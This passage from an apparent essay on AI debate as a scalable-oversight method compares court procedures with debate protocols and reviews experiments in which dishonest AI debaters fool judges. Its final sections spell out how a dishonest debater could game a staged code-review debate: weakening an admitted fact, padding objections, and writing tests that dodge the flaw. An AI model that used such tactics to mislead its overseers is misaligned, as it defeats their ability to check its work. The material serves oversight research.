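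The charge is not always large enough. Suppose developers set the stakes for ρ = 4, and an honest prover offers an argument that splits three times, each time into eight subclaims that must all be true. An estimator that accepts this true conclusion loses 1/256 to the prover. An estimator that rejects it can say that exactly one of the 512 final claims is false, without saying which. Its error on each final claim is then only 1/512, and that is all it loses, so it does better by rejecting the true conclusion.

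Many good arguments have this form. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, as does a long calculation such as the three hundred linked estimates for the bridge. Raising the stakes to suit ρ = 8 would protect the honest prover in this example, but only with the very weak reward in the last row of the table.

Sometimes the prover can find a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Both debaters may be unable to tell which line has a bug, and the estimator can reasonably say there is probably one somewhere. The prover's best reply is to supply enough tests that the program very likely works even if a few of them are poor evidence.

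Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested a general method of supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. With three independent measurements that are each 5% likely to be wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if errors can occur in pairs, the majority may be wrong up to 7.5% of the time, which is worse than relying on one measurement. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so a judge who wrongly believes it is could accept a false conclusion.

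Without such a vote, instability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because soundness doesn't require stability. This matters for Buhl and colleagues' 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues infer a model's honesty from its success in debate training, with further assumptions about training and deployment. Obfuscation would invalidate that inference, since a model could succeed by making arguments that nobody can refute.

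Prover-estimator debate partly repairs this. Developers could look at the prover's average reward after training. A reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) would suggest that the prover nearly always answers correctly, and a much lower one would be a sign that training had failed or that the questions had no stable arguments. This check works only if the estimator is also well trained, because a dishonest prover can earn a high reward from a poor estimator. The judge in the last round must be reliable too. Irving accepts that systematic human errors, such as a habit of believing good news, remain a serious problem for the method.

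### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem". In Barnes's view, obfuscation had always been a problem of completeness. Developers can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then they lose the honest arguments that look the same.

Barnes wants a protocol that can distinguish two situations. In the first, the debaters understand the subject well enough that, if the argument had a flaw, they would quickly know which part contained it. For example, a mathematician can often tell at once whether a proposed lemma is right, even if the written proof is long and needs every step. In the second, the debaters would have no idea where to look. Stability does not distinguish the two situations, because it depends on how the conclusion follows from the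 subclaims and not on what the debaters understand.

Some knowledge may have no stable argument. Barnes mentions translation that a model has learned without any translated examples. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly using countless small patterns in the language, but there may be no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow.

Irving agreed with Barnes. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, thought the result should still change the views of people who had not realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. The July 2026 version keeps "avoiding obfuscation" in its title, but the abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem under certain stability assumptions.

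Barnes's objection seems right about the original examples. Prover-estimator debate would probably still reject many of the honest physics arguments from OpenAI's experiments, because their conclusions depended on so many steps. But a dishonest prover no longer benefits from the confusion, which is valuable in training even if some true answers go unrewarded.

### A first experiment

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports what seems to be the only attempt so far to train models with this protocol. Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger commercial models acted as the final judge.

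Training updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. This follows the theory, which requires an estimator that has adapted to the prover's current strategy. But neither model clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

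Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the protocol. They attribute the failures to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not simply to scale. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The models were very small by current standards, and the debates were shallow. The prover barely changed from its starting point, so the experiment couldn't show what behavior the rewards would eventually produce. The estimator learned from the commercial models' labels rather than from the debate's rewards. Guan and Hou also built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscation.

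They suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then adding the prover, and finally introducing hidden flaws. Barnes would judge such experiments by whether the method gets the right answer with very high reliability, not by whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposes a test in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so checking its steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

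## The procedures compared, and a debate that uses them

All these procedures require someone to choose which disputes the judge will hear. They differ in who chooses and in what happens if the choice is wrong.

| Procedure | Who picks the issues | When | Who pays for a wrong choice | Can it be reopened? | Trouble it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial conference | The lawyers, with the judge | Before trial | Nobody directly | Yes, to prevent manifest injustice | Swamping | Strong on time (an experiment on 3,000 cases found no saving), weak on quality |
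| Tax Court stipulation | Each side, by denying statements | Before trial | A party that evades, since the court treats the fact as admitted | Yes, if justice requires | Swamping | No comparison of similar cases |
| Experts' lists (science court, joint statements) | The opposing experts | Before the hearing | Nobody | In England, yes, because the parties aren't bound | Swamping | A few informal trials and small surveys |
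| List of issues | The parties draft it and the judge settles it | Soon after the defence | Mostly the side that has to search for documents | Yes, with the judge's approval | Swamping | Surveys of users, mostly unfavourable |
| Cap on patent claims | Each side, from its own points | In stages before trial | The side that chose badly | Only for a point that raises a different issue | Swamping | Counts of dropped claims, with no comparison |
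| Summary judgment | The party that asks for it | Usually after the exchange of evidence | Both sides, in lawyers' time | On appeal | Swamping | Good on how often courts grant it, none on accuracy |
| Split trial | The judge | Before trial | Both sides, if they have to repeat evidence | On appeal | Swamping | Fair on time; mock trials show that it can change verdicts |
| OpenAI's debate rules | A debater who pays, or chance | After each round | The debater who chose | Rarely | Swamping | Informal tests without accuracy rates |
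| Prover-estimator debate | The prover, after seeing the estimator's probabilities | Each round | The prover, if it misjudges the estimator's error | No | Obfuscation, if the argument is stable | A theorem, and one unsuccessful attempt at training by Guan and Hou |

The procedures also differ in what happens to the disputes that nobody hears, which the table doesn't show. The Tax Court treats an unchallenged statement as true. A judge who drops a dispute as immaterial leaves it unanswered, and a split trial only postpones the remaining issues. Choosing the wrong dispute to hear does the most damage in a recursive debate, because the debate never returns to the other subclaims.

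Another difference is how much the person choosing the issues knows. In most of these procedures, people who know the case propose the issues and the judge approves them. The blog post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which a debate judge chose alone what to check. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The judge hadn't read the descriptions of the countries, but could ask another model whether they supported a particular statement.

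| Statements the judge could check | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. With only a few checks, both judges sometimes changed a right verdict to a wrong one. When the smaller judge did this, it had usually confirmed a true but irrelevant statement and then trusted the dishonest debater who made it. The larger judge's mistakes came more often from the checking model, which called a statement false if it included a detail missing from the description, so part of the harm came from a fault in the experiment. The irrelevant checks are more worrying, because a judge who knows little about a subject often can't tell what matters.

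### Experiments that look for the issue first

Nobody seems to have added a separate issue-selecting stage to a judged debate while keeping everything else the same. The closest experiments only weakly support adding one.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The models had up to five turns. In each turn, both named the crux (the specific point behind their disagreement), and either could switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then read the discussion and answered the question. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides and 57.0% after two independent sets of arguments.

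Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. But when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, the discussions still averaged about 59% and the debates about 42%. So the discussions did help find the right answer.

It is unclear whether naming the crux caused the improvement, because the models in the discussions were also the only ones that could change their answers. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the judge rarely had to decide a crux. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, which a debate protocol can't do.

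*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method without debaters, in which a model wrote three solutions to each question and identified claims on which they conflicted. A verifier then received up to three of these conflicts, but not the final answers. Compared with a simple vote among the same three solutions, the method raised average accuracy from 72.09% to 72.74% with one model and from 66.17% to 66.58% with another.

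The method included something close to a materiality screen, since a refuted claim could trigger a correction only if the majority's answer depended on it. In a test on 160 questions, the method got 118 right with this restriction and 119 without it, while the simple vote got 116. These differences are far too small to show whether the restriction helps.

A rigid procedure can also hinder a judge. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had a model choose between competing solutions. It either reasoned freely or filled in a form that included finding the first step at which the solutions diverged. Free reasoning did better on all three sets of problems, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 percentage points. The form also asked the model to check quoted facts and conditions, so looking for the diverging step may not have caused the worse results.

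In *CLAIR-Fin*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) sent claims about a central bank's annual report to debate only if the evidence for them was thin, as it was for about 65% of the claims. When they removed the debate, a score for how well the sources supported the answers fell from 0.889 to 0.770. They didn't test debating every claim, so the result shows that debate helped but doesn't show whether selecting the claims did.

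### Twelve objections to a code change

The following example uses invented numbers, and nobody has tested it as a protocol. A programmer wants to merge a change into the program that runs an online shop, which means adding it to the version everyone uses. The change makes the program retry failed card payments. One debater, the defender, argues that the change is safe to merge, and the other, the critic, argues that it isn't. The shop has defined a safe change in advance as one that doesn't charge anyone wrongly, expose card details or lose payment records.

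The critic states twelve objections in up to 25 words each. The defender has to accept each one, reword it, or deny it with a reason.

| Objection | Defender's answer | After the materiality screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variable names are confusing | Accepts | Dropped |
| 2. Comments are out of date | Accepts | Dropped |
| 3. One function is too long | Accepts | Dropped |
| 4. The layout breaks house style | Accepts | Dropped |
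| 5. No test covers refunds | Accepts | Kept for the default rule |
| 6. Checkout becomes slower | Denies | Dropped |
| 7. The change uses an outdated library | Denies | Kept |
| 8. A late reply from the bank causes a second charge | Denies | Kept |
| 9. The error log stores card numbers | Denies | Kept |
| 10. Retries continue after a customer cancels | Denies | Kept |
| 11. The monthly sales report breaks | Denies | Dropped |
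| 12. Two retries at once overwrite a payment record | Denies | Kept |

The debaters agree on the facts without the judge, who has read nothing so far. The defender then asks the judge to drop objections 1 to 7 and 11 because they couldn't make the change unsafe even if true. The judge reads these eight objections and a 25-word reason for dropping each, 400 words in total.

The critic responds to two of the eight objections, in 25 words each. It says the outdated library has a known security hole that could expose card details, and that the missing refund tests will matter if nobody can find a specific flaw. The judge keeps both objections and drops the other six.

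Five disputes remain. The critic estimates how likely each is to succeed, and a program orders them by the rule used for split trials, with words in place of days. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) serves a similar aim by giving top priority to tests that would flip the result.

| Objection | Words to argue it | Chance of success | Words divided by chance |
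|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Card numbers in the log | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| 8. Second charge | 300 | 60% | 500 |
| 12. Overwritten record | 300 | 20% | 1,500 |
| 10. Retries after cancelling | 200 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 7. Outdated library | 150 | 5% | 3,000 |

Any one of these would make the change unsafe, so the debate ends as soon as one succeeds. Elasky and colleagues gave their judge much the same rule for visual puzzles, where one verified mismatch was enough to reject an answer. If objection 8 is right, the judge rejects objection 9, then upholds objection 8 and stops after 400 words of argument.

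If all five objections fail, the critic may still suspect a flaw that it can't find. Under the default rule, the defender then has to support the change with tests that a program can run. Both sides have agreed that no test covers refunds, so the defender adds tests for them. The judge reads a 250-word summary of the results with the critic's reply. If the tests pass, the shop merges the change and the defender wins. If the defender can't supply adequate tests, the shop doesn't merge it, but neither debater wins.

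The defender bears the burden of proof because a wrong approval could charge customers twice, but the critic isn't rewarded just for raising doubt. A court can't easily separate its decision from who wins.

Other designs also allow a debate to end without a winner. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a debate could go undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing argument. This rule was meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) sends a disputed claim to people when a panel of judge models disagrees, and drops the case if the people can't resolve it.

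Asking a single model whether it is undecided looks less reliable. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges use verdicts such as "conflicting" too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. The default is safer if it depends on something a program can check, such as whether the tests pass.

| Stage | Words read if objection 8 is right | Words read if the change is safe |
|---|---|---|
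| Agreement of facts | 0 | 0 |
| Materiality screen | 450 | 450 |
| Hearings in order | 400 | 1,050 |
| Default rule | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 850 | 1,750 |

Suppose each of the other seven objections would take 150 words to argue. Arguing all twelve would then take 2,100 words. If only objection 8 were right, a judge who read the objections in random order and stopped at the first one that succeeded would read about 1,200 words on average. The procedure reduces the reading by about 30% in that case, and by about 17% if the change is safe and the judge has to read every objection.

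The saving depends heavily on how long the trivial disputes would have been. The screen uses 450 words and removes 900 words of argument. If each dropped objection had taken only 75 words to argue, the screen would have saved nothing, much like the pretrial conferences in New Jersey.

### How a dishonest debater could attack it

During the agreement of facts, a dishonest defender could accept objection 8 in a weaker form, such as "a late reply from the bank can cause a second payment request". This is true but sounds harmless, because many banks ignore repeated requests. If the critic accepts the new wording, nobody will argue about the second charge. The critic should be free to reject the new wording, and an accepted statement should include its consequence for the customer.

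The materiality screen is easier to abuse. A dishonest critic could invent reasons to keep all eight objections, for instance that confusing names might lead a future programmer to make a mistake. If the judge kept everything, the total for a safe change would rise to 2,800 words, which is worse than having no procedure. The shop's definition helps because it covers only what this change does. Developers could also limit the critic to rescuing three objections from the screen, although a critic with four good ones would lose one.

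Inflated estimates do little harm to the ordering when the change is safe, because the judge has to hear all five objections anyway. When the change is unsafe, an honest critic would put its best objection first. But a critic may instead lead with the objection most likely to fool the judge. A scoring rule can't prevent this if it relies on that judge's verdict.

One mistaken verdict is enough to reject a safe change. If the judge wrongly upholds a false objection 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in five false objections is about 41%. Requiring a second judge to confirm any successful objection would cut this to about 5% if the judges' errors were independent. But under the same assumption, if each judge recognises a real flaw 90% of the time, both will recognise it only 81% of the time. Developers would have to decide whether rejecting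 safe changes or missing real flaws matters more.

At the default stage, a dishonest defender could write thirty tests that all avoid late replies from the bank. Letting the critic choose half the tests would make this harder, provided the rules limit the total so the critic can't keep asking for more. A flaw that neither debater can locate may still escape every test, and the default rule only determines who bears that risk.

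### Where debaters differ from lawyers

Unlike litigants, debaters usually can't settle. Carro and colleagues, for example, told theirs that they were "not allowed to concede". The time that Toronto's conferences saved through settlements is therefore a poor guide to AI debate, and the New Jersey result is a better one. Letting debaters agree on an answer would save work, but they might agree on a wrong one, as happened in roughly a third of all cases in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

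Many lawyers bill by the hour, so the extra work a procedure creates matters more in court than in AI debate. But the cost of that work also discourages lawyers from padding a case. Caps and penalties are therefore probably more important in AI debate, where padding takes almost no effort.

Besides finding the truth, courts have to end disputes and give each side a fair hearing, so they don't reopen a case whenever another judge might decide it differently. Developers can reopen as many debates as they like to check a screen, which makes audits and appeals more useful than they are in court. The standard for summary judgment is strict partly to protect a litigant's right to a trial. Debaters have no such right, so a debate screen needs to be only as strict as accuracy requires.

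Developers can rerun a debate with one rule changed, so they needn't rely on surveys as the English courts did. A lawsuit can't be tried again with the same witnesses and no memory of the first trial. Reruns add overhead, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out about its own protocol, because restoring a real model means copying its saved state each time.

Rerunning is also an alternative to narrowing. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 claims with fixed evidence. A single judge was right on 186 claims, and a majority vote of five readings by the same model was right on 196. In a more elaborate procedure, two models proposed findings and a third audited them. When the findings supported a verdict, a program substituted it for the judge's. This procedure was right on 195 claims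 and used a similar amount of computation. A fair test of a staged debate should therefore include a comparison with repeated ordinary debates that use the same total computation.

Repetition can't correct an error that every copy makes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research on 71 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. This is a further reason not to treat agreed facts as settled, and it weakens the case for relying on a second judge of the same kind.

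Using different model families may help, but the evidence is mixed. An auditor from another family made no difference in the fact-checking study. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), however, a Gemini verifier approved claimed solutions to an open mathematical problem in three of twelve cases, and a GPT verifier rejected all three.

Finally, developers train debaters on whether they win. A lawyer may learn to exploit a procedural rule over a career, but a model can practise against the same rule in thousands of debates. Abuses seen in court, such as blanket denials and padded lists, are therefore likely to be more common in AI debate unless the rules stop them from helping a debater win. A rule that works well with existing models may fail once debaters have trained under it, so developers should test it again after training.
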